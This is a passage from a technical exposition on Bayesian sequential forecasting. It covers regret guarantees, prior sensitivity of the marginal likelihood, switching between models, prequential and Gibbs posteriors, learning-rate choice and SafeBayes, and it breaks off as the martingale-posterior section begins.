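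Sancetta requires only that the prior give positive probability to every such neighbourhood of the true value. This is enough for the average regret per observation to vanish, but not to guarantee that the posterior converges to the true parameter. A Bayesian can therefore forecast well in the long run without recovering the parameter. In one of Sancetta's examples, each value is θ times the previous value plus noise. Econometricians usually need separate methods for the case θ = 1, where the series wanders without settling around a mean, but the forecasting guarantee covers that case too.

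### Where a rival can still gain

Exact Bayes is a strong sequential predictor under the log score. A rival who always predicts with model k from the analyst's mixture can gain at most log(1/wₖ) over her in total, however long the sequence runs, where wₖ is the prior weight she gives that model. A rival with a better model can gain more, but the analyst could add that model to her mixture. A predictive-first method must therefore improve on exact Bayes in some other way.

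The guarantees apply only to forecasts from the exact posterior, which nobody can calculate for large models. They also concern the log score, which may not measure the errors that matter most to the user. A flood warning service, for example, may care much more about errors at high water than about the average logarithm of its probabilities. This difference matters less if the model is correct. Sancetta shows that when a loss never exceeds M, a regret of R nats over T steps limits the average excess loss to M√(2R/T), which is about 0.08M for 3 nats over 1,000 steps. If the model is misspecified, there is no such protection, and the parameter with the best log score may be a poor choice for flood warnings.

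Some models also have no usable likelihood. An epidemic simulator may easily generate artificial outbreaks without providing a formula for the probability of a real one, and Bayes' rule needs that probability to update the prior. Finally, a rival method may combine models or switch between them. The bound compares the mixture with each individual model on the list, but a fixed blend of two models' forecasts can score better than either model, and so can switching from one to the other at the right time.

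Clarke and Yao call a problem M-closed when one of the listed predictors is eventually right. Exact Bayes is strongest on these problems, but Clarke and Yao note that the eventually right predictor may not be the best one while data are scarce, because a simpler predictor has less to estimate and its lower variance can outweigh its bias.

### Approximate posteriors

An approximation that is good enough at the end of a data set may still forecast badly along the way, and a sequential forecaster suffers for every bad forecast. Until recently, the general guarantees for approximate posteriors allowed regret to grow like √T over T steps, which is much faster than log T. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, proved a sharper result. It uses two distances. Let εₜ be the typical distance of the exact posterior from the target parameter after t observations,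 and let αₜ be the typical distance between the approximate and exact posteriors. Ohn measures both by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The extra regret from approximation is then at most a constant times

Σₜ (εₜαₜ + αₜ²)

Both terms are products because the expected loss is flat at its minimum. A small displacement from the target parameter raises the expected loss only in proportion to the square of the displacement, so an approximation error adds less to the loss as the exact posterior approaches the target.

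If both distances shrink like 1/√t, each term is 1/t and the sum grows like log T. Over 10,000 steps, the sum is about 20. A cruder analysis that added up the αₜ would give about 200. This slow growth requires the approximation to keep improving. If αₜ stayed at 0.1, the squared term alone would add 100 over the same period and keep growing in proportion to T.

Ohn applies the theorem to three kinds of model. The first is linear prediction with a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with a single minimum). The approximation comes from a sampling algorithm that takes noisy steps downhill, and the regret remains logarithmic. The second model has infinitely many parameters. It predicts yes-or-no observations about items in an endless catalogue, where item j comes up with probability proportional to 1/j². The approximate forecaster updates only the first m items and leaves the rest at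 their priors. Under one smoothness assumption, the exact posterior needs memory that grows like √T, while the truncated one needs only T^(1/5) and still achieves the best possible rate of regret. At T = 100,000, these are about 316 and 10, ignoring constants. The third is Gaussian process regression, which puts a prior directly on functions. A compressed posterior with relatively few components has the same regret rate as the full one.

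These results require the data to have a fixed stochastic target, so they don't cover an opponent who chooses the outcomes. The strongly convex case also excludes the weights of an ordinary neural network, because its loss has many separate minima. The theorem proves that a practical kind of procedure can achieve logarithmic regret, but the sampling algorithm restarts after every observation and its number of steps can grow with t, so it may need a lot of computation.

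### Vague priors

Analysts often choose a very wide prior to keep it from influencing the result. This can work for the posterior but fail badly for the cumulative score. Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2018) give a simple case in *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score*. Observations come from N(μ, 1), and the prior for μ is N(0, σ₀²). The forecast for the first observation is N(0, σ₀² + 1), which becomes extremely spread out as σ₀ grows. Raising σ₀ from 100 to 10,000 adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the cumulative score. Almost all of this comes from the first forecast, since a single observation roughly locates μ and later forecasts hardly depend on σ₀.

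An extra 4.6 nats can reverse a comparison. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 points around a straight line and compared constant, linear and quadratic models. They varied the prior variance of the slope and curvature coefficients. The models' accumulated scores, with the sign changed so that lower is better, were as follows.

| Prior variance | Constant | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
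| 0.1 | 158.82 | 155.57 | 156.12 |
| 1 | 158.82 | 156.26 | 157.80 |
| 10,000 | 158.82 | 160.81 | 166.93 |

The straight line scores better than the constant under the first two priors but worse under the widest, on the same data. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times as wide and raises the scores by close to 4.6 for each coefficient affected. A still wider prior would make the gap between the two models as large as we like.

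Fong and Holmes recommend reserving part of the data for training and scoring only the later forecasts. With 10% reserved, the straight-line model has the best score under all three priors.

Shao and colleagues keep all the forecasts but change the score. The Hyvärinen score of a forecast density p at the outcome y is

2 (log p)″(y) + [(log p)′(y)]²

where the primes are derivatives with respect to y. Multiplying p by a constant adds a constant to log p, and the derivatives remove it. For a normal forecast N(m, v) the score is −2/v + (y − m)²/v². As v grows, both terms go to zero, so a vague prior can no longer add an unlimited penalty. The score is still proper. If the true variance is v*, the expected score of a forecast with the right mean is −2/v + v*/v², which is lowest at v = v*.

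Shao and colleagues found the Hyvärinen score noisier to estimate by simulation than the marginal likelihood. They also proved that, when neither model contains the other, the score eventually selects the one closer to the process that generated the data, under assumptions they describe as strong. The choice is harder when both models are correct and one contains the other, such as a straight line and a quadratic when the data follow a line. The main terms of the score then no longer separate the models, and the result depends on a small penalty for uncertainty about the parameters.

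In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) don't regard sensitivity to the prior as a defect. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, and a prior spread over absurd values makes them improbable. This seems right if the prior is part of the hypothesis, but it is less persuasive when the analyst chose σ₀ = 10,000 only to avoid thinking about the prior.

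### The weight of early forecasts

The accumulated score counts the first forecast as heavily as the last, and vague priors are an extreme case of this. Fong and Holmes make this equal weighting precise by relating the marginal likelihood to cross-validation. Leave-p-out cross-validation holds out p observations, forecasts each from the remaining n − p, and averages the scores over every possible choice of held-out set. The sum of these averages over p = 1, 2, …, n is exactly minus the log marginal likelihood.

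We can check the identity with the four tosses 1, 1, 0, 1. With all four held out there is no training data, and the average score is 0.693. With three held out it is 0.752, with two 0.765, and with one 0.786. The four averages add up to 3.00, as before. The identity holds because the accumulated log score of an exchangeable model does not depend on the order of the data. If we average over all orders, the score of the first forecast is the leave-four-out score, that of the second is the leave-three-out score, and so on.

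The first tenth of the terms in the cumulative score come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. The score may therefore be a poor guide to which model will forecast best once fitted to all the data.

Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. One model allowed all nine frequencies, and the other only three. With more than 50 points, the larger model made better forecasts. But its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller model (higher is better), because its early predictions were so much worse. The smaller model had the higher marginal likelihood until the data set reached 297 points.

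Their proposed remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first m − 1 terms from the sum:

Σₜ₌ₘⁿ log m(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Conditioning on 85 points put the larger model ahead by about 17 nats. A better prior also solved the problem. The waves in the data became weaker at higher frequencies, but the original prior treated all frequencies alike. A nine-frequency model whose prior matched this decline forecast well from the start and also had the higher marginal likelihood.

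Lotfi and colleagues then tested the two criteria on 25 neural network architectures for classifying images. With a tight prior on the weights, networks with higher marginal likelihoods tended to be more accurate on new images. With looser priors this correlation became negative, although the prior had little effect on accuracy. The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy under every prior. Some of the marginal likelihood's failure may come from the Laplace approximation used to calculate it, which replaces the posterior with a single normal distribution around one optimum. They show that this approximation penalises large networks too heavily.

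Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, a critique of their work, argues that the conditional version can fail in the same way. Suppose one model has a poor prior but can eventually come close to the truth, while another has a good prior but cannot get as close. The second starts ahead, but the first eventually overtakes it. Dropping early terms helps only if the cut-off comes late enough, and with a complex model even a large data set may be too small for that. Kirsch also points out that the conditional score adds up forecasts from a model that keeps learning from the held-out data, whereas the usual test score judges each held-out point separately, with the training data fixed. The two scores agree in the limit of unlimited data but can rank models differently before then.

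Which terms to count depends on what the forecasts are for. The smaller model would have been better for forecasting every one of the 100 points, and the marginal likelihood correctly records this. But if we already have all 100 points and need a model for the next thousand, how well it predicted the third point matters little.

### Switching between models

Averaging over models is meant to let the smaller model dominate at first and the larger one later. Van Erven and colleagues showed that this change can come much too late to give good forecasts throughout.

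Two simple models forecast *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. A first-order Markov chain forecasts each character from the one before it, and a second-order chain uses the previous two. The second-order chain can represent more structure but has far more parameters to estimate. With a 50-character alphabet, for example, it would have 122,500 free parameters, compared with 2,450 for the first-order chain.

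The first-order chain predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). After that, the second-order chain predicted better. But a Bayesian average weights each model by the probability it gave to all the data so far, and at 100,000 characters the second-order chain's weight was around 2^(−40,000). The average kept predicting like the first-order chain until the two cumulative scores were equal, at about 310,000 characters. For those 210,000 characters it used the worse model and lost about 0.19 bits per character compared with the second-order chain.

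The mixture guarantee still held. With equal prior weights, the average's accumulated score was always within one bit of the better model's. But a forecaster who switched models at 100,000 characters would have scored 40,000 bits better than either model.

The remedy is to put the prior on switching plans instead of models. Each plan specifies which model to start with, when to change, and which model to use next. The switch distribution is the Bayesian mixture of all such plans, so the mixture guarantee applies to each of them. Van Erven and colleagues suggest priors that fall off slowly, such as 1/(t(t + 1)) for a switch at time t and 1/(k(k + 1)) for model k. If we also halve the prior probability for each additional switch, the plan "start with model 1, change to model 2 after 100,000 characters" has a prior penalty of about 39 bits, which is negligible compared with the 40,000 bits it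 saves. With these priors, the switch distribution loses at most one bit to the ordinary average when switching doesn't help. The computing time is proportional to the number of models times the number of observations.

Van Erven and colleagues connect the late switching to an old dilemma in model selection. Bayes factors usually find the true model eventually if it is among the candidates, but they can lead to slow learning when it isn't and larger models only approximate it more closely. Leave-one-out cross-validation often predicts better in that situation, but it may never settle on the true model when there is one. Under the conditions they study, the switch distribution both finds the true model and predicts well. One case is estimating a smooth density with a histogram, where the number of bins should grow with the number of observations, n. The lowest achievable worst-case regret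 grows like n^(1/3), and the switch distribution attains it. Earlier theory suggests that the regret of ordinary Bayesian averaging has an extra factor of (log n)^(2/3), which is nearly 6 for a million observations. They had no formal proof of this, though their experiments also suggested it.

The switch distribution is still Bayesian, but it drops the assumption, implicit in a prior over models, that a single model is best at every sample size. Sancetta uses a similar idea for a source that itself changes over time. After each observation, the forecaster mixes the current posterior with earlier ones, so that parameter values that predicted well in the past can regain weight quickly if old conditions return.

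### Order and horizon

Under a uniform prior, the outcomes 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1 both have probability 1/20 and an accumulated log score of 3.00. Other scores depend on the order of the outcomes. If the penalty is the squared difference between the outcome and the forecast probability of heads, the totals are 1.084 and 1.104. Fong and Holmes consider scores that average a decreasing function of a loss over the posterior and take the logarithm. They prove that the total is independent of the order of the data only if that function is the exponential used in the Bayesian update. With the usual loss, minus the log-likelihood, this gives the log score. The accumulated Hyvärinen score protects against vague priors but depends on the order of the data.

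Even the log score depends on order if the forecasts don't come from an exchangeable model. Suppose a forecaster applies the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) to the last two tosses only. She gives 1, 1, 0, 1 a probability of 1/24 and 0, 1, 1, 1 a probability of 1/16, so her scores are 3.18 and 2.77. The score should depend on order when the tosses are listed as they happened, because her rule assumes that order matters. If the data are survey responses in an arbitrary file order, part of the score reflects only that order. Averaging over many random orders reduces the problem but requires repeating the calculation. Lotfi and colleagues averaged over 200 orders in the sine-wave example.

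A central bank may want to forecast inflation two years ahead and care little about next month. The chain rule gives the joint probability of the next ten outcomes as a product of ten one-step-ahead predictions, but it doesn't cover a forecast of the tenth outcome alone. Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024) note in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction* that one-step log scores add up to a Bayes factor, while the popular average of k-step log scores has no direct Bayesian interpretation. A k-step forecast doesn't use the outcomes in between, so multiplying such forecasts doesn't give the probability of the sequence.

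One proposal splits the evidence for one model over another into a part for forecasting k steps ahead and a part for what the models learn from each new observation. In simulations where the true model was known, it scored best when both parts were counted, but a less adequate model could beat it on k-step forecasting alone. In comparisons of models of unemployment, inflation and interest rates in the United States and Poland, the results depended on the forecast horizon.

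The sticky coin shows why long horizons can make it hard to tell models apart. The probability that a toss matches the one k tosses earlier is (1 + 0.8^k)/2, which is 0.9 for k = 1 but only 0.55 for k = 10. A forecaster who knows about the stickiness beats a constant forecast of 1/2 by 0.37 nats per toss at one step, but by only 0.006 at ten. So one-step scores identify the better model much sooner. But if every available model is misspecified, the one with the best one-step score may not forecast best at ten steps, so someone who needs ten-step forecasts has to score those directly.

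Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, show how to compare two forecasting methods as outcomes arrive, using any proper score and any horizon. The analyst stops once the accumulated evidence crosses a boundary set in advance. Under the one-step log score, that evidence would be a likelihood ratio, and standard theory would give the error rates. For other scores it isn't, so Frazier and Poskitt derive the error control from e-values, a generalisation of the gambler's capital. They prove that the comparison ends in finite time with probability one. In their simulations, it detected differences more reliably than the usual tests where those tests tend to fail.

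## Predictive consistency and the prequential posterior

If a model contains the distribution that generates the data, its posterior usually narrows around the true parameter. A misspecified model has no true parameter, but its posterior generally narrows too. For independent observations, it usually does so around the parameter whose distribution is closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Write p* for the true distribution and p_θ for the model's. The divergence is

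D(p* ‖ p_θ) = E[log p*(x)] − E[log p_θ(x)]

where both expectations assume that x comes from p*. This is the expected log score of p_θ minus that of the truth, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The parameter that minimises it is the Kullback-Leibler projection of the truth onto the model. It is also the parameter with the best expected log score.

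Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a coin model that allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the true probability is 0.6. The divergence is 0.105 nats for 0.8 and 0.382 nats for 0.2, so the posterior settles on 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. Starting from even odds, 60 heads in 100 tosses give odds of 4²⁰ to one, or about a trillion to one, in favour of the incorrect value 0.8.

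Misspecification also makes the posterior converge more slowly. In 50 tosses, the real coin has about a 10% chance of landing heads 25 times or fewer, in which case the posterior doesn't favour 0.8. If the probability of heads really were 0.8, that chance would be about two in a million.

For models with infinitely many parameters, *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) credits the concentration results for independent data to Kleijn and van der Vaart and to De Blasi and Walker, and those for dependent data to Shalizi. Grünwald and van Ommen stress that such theorems need stronger conditions than the corresponding theorems for correct models.

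### A best parameter that depends on the data

With dependent data, the best parameter may differ from one realised sequence to another. Skouras and Dawid's 2000 technical report, *Consistency in misspecified models*, gives a simple example. Let X₀ be a single draw from N(0, 1), and let every observation be Yₜ = X₀ + Xₜ, where Xₜ is independent noise from N(0, 1). The model forecasts the same θ at every step, and the loss is squared error.

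Over all the sequences that might have occurred, Yₜ has mean 0 and variance 2, so the expected loss is

E(Yₜ − θ)² = 2 + θ²

which is lowest at θ = 0. But on the observed sequence, the constant with the lowest accumulated loss is the average of the observations, which tends to X₀. If X₀ is 1.3, the estimate tends to 1.3. Judged against the target of 0, it is inconsistent.

The problem is the target, which averages over sequences with different values of X₀. Once X₀ is 1.3, every observation comes from N(1.3, 1), and forecasting the constant θ has an expected loss of (1.3 − θ)² + 1. This risk is 1 for θ = 1.3 and 2.69 for θ = 0. The constant 0 does best on average across sequences, but that doesn't matter to someone forecasting this one.

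The forecaster never observes X₀ directly, but this makes little difference. Given that the first t − 1 observations add up to S, the next one has distribution N(S/t, 1 + 1/t). After 99 observations with an average of 1.3, the best constant prediction for the next observation is 1.287, and its risk is 1.01.

Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Prequential posteriors*, adopt the standard that Skouras and Dawid drew from this example. Let ℓₜ(θ) be the loss at step t of the forecast that θ gives. The average one-step-ahead risk is

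R_T(θ) = (1/T) Σₜ E[ℓₜ(θ) | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁]

An estimator is predictively consistent if its distance from the minimiser of R_T tends to zero as T grows. Sinha-Roy (2026), in slides also titled *Prequential posteriors*, contrasts this with the traditional approach, which averages each loss over all possible pasts instead of conditioning on the one that occurred. The idea resembles the weak prequential principle, but R_T cannot be calculated in practice because it depends on the true conditional distributions, which no assessor has.

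The example hardly seems to be a case of misspecification. Its observations are exchangeable, and given X₀ they are independent draws from N(X₀, 1), so 1.3 is the true parameter for this sequence, and predictive consistency agrees with ordinary consistency. But the definition also works when no parameter is true on any sequence. When the independent-tosses model forecasts the sticky coin, about half the tosses have a 0.9 probability of heads and the other half 0.1. The constant forecast with the lowest average risk is therefore 1/2, and the estimate converges to it. That forecast is useless for the sticky coin, so predictive consistency alone does not ensure useful forecasts.

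Some families of forecasts are too flexible for any method to achieve even this much on every process. Dawid and Tewari (2020), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, compared a learner's conditional risk along the realised sequence with that of the best fixed rule in a family. They proved that a learner can match the best rule on every process only if it can also do so on every individual sequence, including those an opponent chooses. Threshold rules, which predict yes when x exceeds θ, are easy to learn from independent data but cannot be learned on every sequence. An opponent can place each new x in the middle of the range of thresholds that still fit the data, then toss a coin for the answer. The learner is wrong half the time, even though some threshold fits all the answers so far. Any proof of predictive consistency therefore needs assumptions about the forecasts,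 the loss or the process.

### A posterior from accumulated scores

Sinha Roy and colleagues build a posterior on the same accumulated loss. Let L_T(θ) be the sum of ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓ_T(θ), and let π(θ) be the prior. The prequential posterior is

π(θ | y₁, …, y_T) ∝ π(θ) exp(−γ L_T(θ))

This is a Gibbs posterior, in which a chosen loss replaces the negative log-likelihood. The learning rate γ > 0 sets the weight of the data relative to the prior.

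If the loss is the log score, then L_T(θ) is the negative log-likelihood of θ, by the chain rule, and setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. So ordinary Bayesian inference already weights each parameter by its record of one-step-ahead predictions, and the prequential posterior lets the analyst change the score and the learning rate. Both posteriors score each θ's forecasts separately, whereas the marginal likelihood scores forecasts averaged over the posterior.

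The main reason for changing the score is that many forecasting models, like the epidemic simulator mentioned earlier, have no usable likelihood. Another example is a neural network that turns past weather and random noise into simulated maps for tomorrow. Sinha Roy and colleagues use the energy score, which needs only simulations. For a forecast distribution Q and outcome y, it is

2E‖X − y‖ − E‖X − X′‖

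where X and X′ are independent draws from Q and the bars denote distance. The first term penalises simulations that land far from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. Without the second term, a forecaster of a single number would do best by naming the median with certainty. With both terms, the score is proper.

If every parameter value is wrong, the choice of score also determines which one comes out best. Frazier, Loaiza Maya and Martin (2018) use this in *Model-Acentric, Focused Bayesian Prediction*, a forerunner of the prequential posterior. They draw candidate forecasters from a prior, score them on a stretch of data, keep those that do well and average their forecasts. In one simulation, each value depended on the previous four and the volatility changed over time, but the candidates used only the previous value and assumed constant volatility. Selecting from 50,000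 candidates by the continuous ranked probability score, which is the energy score for a single number, produced forecasts that beat exact Bayes over 5,000 new observations on all three scores used.

One of those was the log score. This is surprising because exact Bayes with this model should approach the single parameter with the best expected log score. The gain probably came from averaging the forecasts of several retained candidates.

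*Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019), a later paper on the same method, includes scores that count only extreme values, which would suit a flood warning service. When the candidates were less badly misspecified, methods focused on the upper tail performed much like the others, as expected in theory, because any proper score eventually identifies the true forecaster if it is among the candidates. A review, *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2022), describes the method's update as exponential, in the same form as the prequential posterior.

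### Where the posterior concentrates

Sinha Roy and colleagues prove that the prequential posterior concentrates on the best one-step-ahead predictor. The proof starts from the difference between each loss and its expected value given the past. These differences add up to a martingale, so their average tends to zero if the losses aren't too large, and the average loss on the data therefore approaches R_T(θ). A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated for much the same reason.

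To make this hold for all parameters at once, they assume that the parameter space is closed and bounded, that the loss changes smoothly with θ, and that R_T converges to a limiting function with a single, well-separated minimum θ*, which may depend on the realised sequence, as X₀ does. Earlier results for networks trained on such scores required the process to be asymptotically stationary and distant observations to become nearly independent, but the new theorem requires neither.

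The prior density must also be continuous and positive at θ*, and the average loss must have bounded third derivatives near θ* and a positive definite matrix of second derivatives H at θ*. Parameters far from θ̂, the minimiser of the observed loss, must have clearly higher observed loss. Then the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of θ* tends to one. With γ = 1, the posterior distribution of √T(θ − θ̂) tends to N(0, H⁻¹).

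This limit gives the posterior's width, but that width may be wrong. In the Skouras-Dawid example, the second derivative of the average squared error is 2, so for γ = 1 the posterior variance is about 1/(2T). But the average of T observations varies around X₀ with variance 1/T, so a 95% interval from this posterior would contain X₀ only about 83% of the time. Setting γ = 1/2 raises the posterior variance to about 1/T, which corrects the coverage.

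The assumptions fit neural networks poorly. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every forecast unchanged, so the best parameter setting is generally not unique. Sinha Roy and colleagues check the main conditions on the loss for a linear time series, but leave verification for flexible networks to future work.

### The sampler and the experiments

Sinha Roy and colleagues sample from the posterior using sequential Monte Carlo, which represents the distribution by a population of parameter settings called particles. They update the particles after each batch of observations, passing through intermediate distributions so that no step changes the target too much. In their usual configuration, they pick 15 of 150 particles, favoring those with higher weights, and move each one ten times using the gradient of the loss. They keep all 150 results, whereas standard versions discard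 the intermediate moves.

They leave out the accept-or-reject step that would correct errors in these moves, because it rejected too many large moves. They also estimate the energy score from a limited number of simulations. The theorem covers the exact posterior, and they acknowledge that its guarantees don't strictly apply to the samples.

The first experiment uses a stationary series in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous five plus N(0, 1) noise. The model has the same form, so it is correctly specified. After each batch of ten observations, the forecasts were tested on 300 new values. One measure was the calibration error, the typical gap between an interval's stated probability and the share of outcomes inside it. Both the calibration error and the size of the forecast errors fell as data accumulated. The experiment is mainly a check that the method works where ordinary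 Bayes could also be used.

The second uses Lorenz 96, a toy model of the atmosphere with eight slow variables, each coupled to 32 fast ones. The forecaster observes only the slow variables, at intervals of roughly one day of weather. Sinha Roy and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with 4,442 parameters to forecast the next state from the previous ten, updating the posterior every 100 observations. They compared it with an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many copies of a physical model and corrects them towards each new observation. The filter's physical model replaced the effect of the fast variables with simple random noise.

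The network's forecasts were worse than the filter's at first but eventually became better, while the filter's hardly improved. On a separate test set of 2,000 observations, the network also kept improving as it learned from more data. The comparison supports learning a flexible model when the available physical one is wrong. It is weaker evidence for the value of the posterior, because the network was compared only with the filter. A comparison with the same network trained to a single best parameter setting, by minimising the same energy score, would be more informative.

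They tested the procedure on real data from WeatherBench, a public collection of weather records. The task was to forecast the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface over Europe one day ahead, on an 8 × 16 grid, from the previous three days. They trained on 1979–1998, updating about once a year, and tested on 1999–2002. Accuracy and calibration improved steadily, and the simulated maps roughly reproduced the real spatial patterns. The experiment included no rival method, so it shows that the procedure can learn from real weather but not how it compares with other forecasters.

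### Choosing the learning rate

Sinha Roy and colleagues set γ = 1 for their theorem, noting that any other value can be absorbed into the loss. This doesn't affect where the posterior concentrates, but with the energy score, the effect of choosing γ = 1 depends on the units of the data. The energy score is a distance, so recording heights in metres instead of kilometres multiplies every score by 1,000, which has the same effect as multiplying γ by 1,000. The log score doesn't have this problem, because a change of units adds the same constant to every parameter's score.

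The Skouras-Dawid example shows how γ affects the spread of the posterior. Suppose 100 observations average 1.3, the prior for θ is N(0, 1) and the loss is squared error. The posterior is then normal with variance 1/(1 + 200γ). The last column of the table is the standard deviation of the forecast for the next observation, assuming noise with variance 1.

| Learning rate γ | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Forecast standard deviation |
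|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 0.302 | 1.044 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.100 | 1.005 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.032 | 1.000 |

The middle row is the ordinary posterior for a normal model with variance 1. From the first row to the last, γ grows a hundredfold and the posterior becomes nearly ten times narrower. But the forecast barely changes, because its spread comes almost entirely from the noise in the next observation.

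McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that this happens generally. Once the posterior has concentrated, its forecasts are nearly the same as those of the single best-fitting parameter, for any γ in a fixed range. The result also holds for misspecified models and for losses other than the log score. When they simulated 1,000 data sets from a normal distribution and varied γ from 0.01 to 100, forecast accuracy barely changed over most of that range. Choosing γ by leave-one-out cross-validation on small data sets usually led to one of two extremes, ignoring the data or ignoring the prior.

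The learning rate γ can still matter in small samples. If a coin lands heads five times in a row, the best-fitting parameter assigns tails a probability of zero, which any finite γ with a sensible prior avoids. McLatchie and colleagues found that the learning rate affected forecasts of binary data in some data sets of 100 observations. But no choice of γ corrects the miscalibration caused by a wrong model, because the forecasts converge to those of the same wrong parameter for every γ.

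In large samples, then, analysts have to choose γ for some other purpose. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) names two common approaches: cross-validation, and tuning γ so that intervals have the right coverage. Coverage here means how often an interval contains the best parameter θ*, because a true parameter may not exist. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that existing methods reflect different goals.

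*When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) describes another rule, from Zafar and Nicholls, which compares the observed data with data simulated from the model. For each γ, the analyst calculates how often simulated data fit the model worse than the real data do, then takes the smallest γ for which this happens at least 10% of the time. In some normal models, this check provides no information about γ. With known noise variance and a flat prior, the posterior mean and the distribution of the simulated data's fit are the same for every γ, so either every γ passes or none does.

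### A regression where Bayes predicts badly

The result of McLatchie and colleagues assumes that the posterior has concentrated. Grünwald and van Ommen show how badly inference can fail when it hasn't. Their example, published in a shorter version in *Bayesian Analysis* in 2017, is an ordinary linear regression with 50 candidate predictors. Each data point independently has a 50% chance of being "easy", meaning that the outcome and all the predictors are exactly zero. Otherwise, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four predictors, plus noise with variance 1/20.

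The model wrongly assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, but it contains the correct regression function, and the easy points lie exactly on that function. The Kullback-Leibler projection has the correct four coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over both kinds of point. One would expect Bayesian inference to recover this projection easily.

Averaging over models with 0 to 50 predictors gave a squared-error risk about three times the best achievable until around 100 observations. The posterior favoured models with far too many predictors and overstated its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. Without the easy points, Bayesian averaging performed very well in both cases.

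The averaging explains this. For any single parameter with noise variance σ²,

log-score risk = (squared-error risk)/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

so a parameter that is nearly best on log score is nearly best on squared error too. This relation fails for an average over parameters. The posterior mixes many regression functions that nearly agree at zero, where half the data lie, and differ elsewhere. The averaged forecast is therefore narrow at zero and wider away from it. That resembles the real data better than any single member of the model does, so the log score is excellent. But the mean of those functions still follows the noise, which makes the squared error large. The guarantee for exact Bayes under the log score holds throughout, and someone who cares only about that score has no reason to change anything.

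Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, called SafeBayes, uses a smaller learning rate and chooses it by sequential prediction. The obvious method would be to pick the γ with the lowest accumulated log score for the averaged forecasts:

Σᵢ −log E_θ[p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

where θ follows the posterior for that γ given the first i − 1 points. This fails, because it rewards the very averaging that caused the trouble, and it tends to select a γ close to 1. SafeBayes swaps the logarithm and the expectation:

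Σᵢ E_θ[−log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

This is the expected score of a forecaster who draws one parameter from the posterior and uses it alone. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two parameters, which assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to what happened. The averaged forecast is 0.5 and scores 0.69, but the expected score of a single draw is 1.20. The two criteria agree when the posterior is concentrated, but SafeBayes penalises a learning rate that leaves the posterior spread over parameters with very different forecasts.

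The experiments used 25 learning rates between 1 and 1/256. When the data included the easy points, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy as it did without the easy points, which is about as good as one could hope for, since half the points carry almost no information. In the main experiment, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct. Using cross-validation to choose γ worked well with squared error but very badly with the log score, so a sequential or held-out test can solve the problem only if its loss matches the purpose of the forecasts.

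Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be difficult, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. The effect was weaker when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero. In one setting, a different prior on the coefficients prevented the failure, but the failure returned when the share of easy points increased. The theoretical guarantee for SafeBayes requires the ratio between any two parameters' forecast densities to be bounded, and it applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one.

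### One best parameter

SafeBayes and the prequential posterior both target a single parameter that predicts well. This restriction can worsen predictions when the truth lies between the members of a model. With the two coins from the start of this section, a forecaster who gives weight 2/3 to the 0.8 coin and 1/3 to the 0.2 coin forecasts heads with the true probability, 0.6. The ordinary posterior concentrates on the 0.8 coin and, in the long run, loses 0.105 nats per toss relative to that forecast.

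A smaller learning rate only delays this. With γ = 0.1 and even prior odds, 60 heads in 100 tosses give odds of 16 to one for the 0.8 coin, and a forecast of 0.76. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are a trillion to one and the forecast is 0.80. More data makes the forecast worse because the loss scores each coin separately, and the 0.8 coin has the lower total loss. The posterior keeps using both coins only if the loss scores their averaged forecast, as it does for predictively oriented posteriors.

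## The martingale posterior

The prequential posterior weights each parameter by how well its forecasts matched what happened, whereas the martingale posterior uses forecasts to simulate unseen observations. Fong and colleagues proposed it because, in their view, a parameter is uncertain only when data are missing. Suppose a polling firm wants to know what share of a town's 10,000 voters support a new bridge, and it has asked 400 of them. With all 10,000 answers, the firm could calculate the share exactly. Its uncertainty about the share is therefore uncertainty about the 9,600 answers it doesn't have, and any probability distribution for those answers implies one for the share.

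Fong, Holmes and Walker keep the 400 known answers fixed and ask what the rest of the town would say. A frequentist would instead ask how the estimate might have changed if the firm had called a different 400 people. Statisticians were already keeping the sample fixed and predicting the rest of a finite population in the 1960s. For a parameter such as a coin's probability of heads, the rest of the population is an endless run of further tosses.

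### What de Finetti and Doob proved

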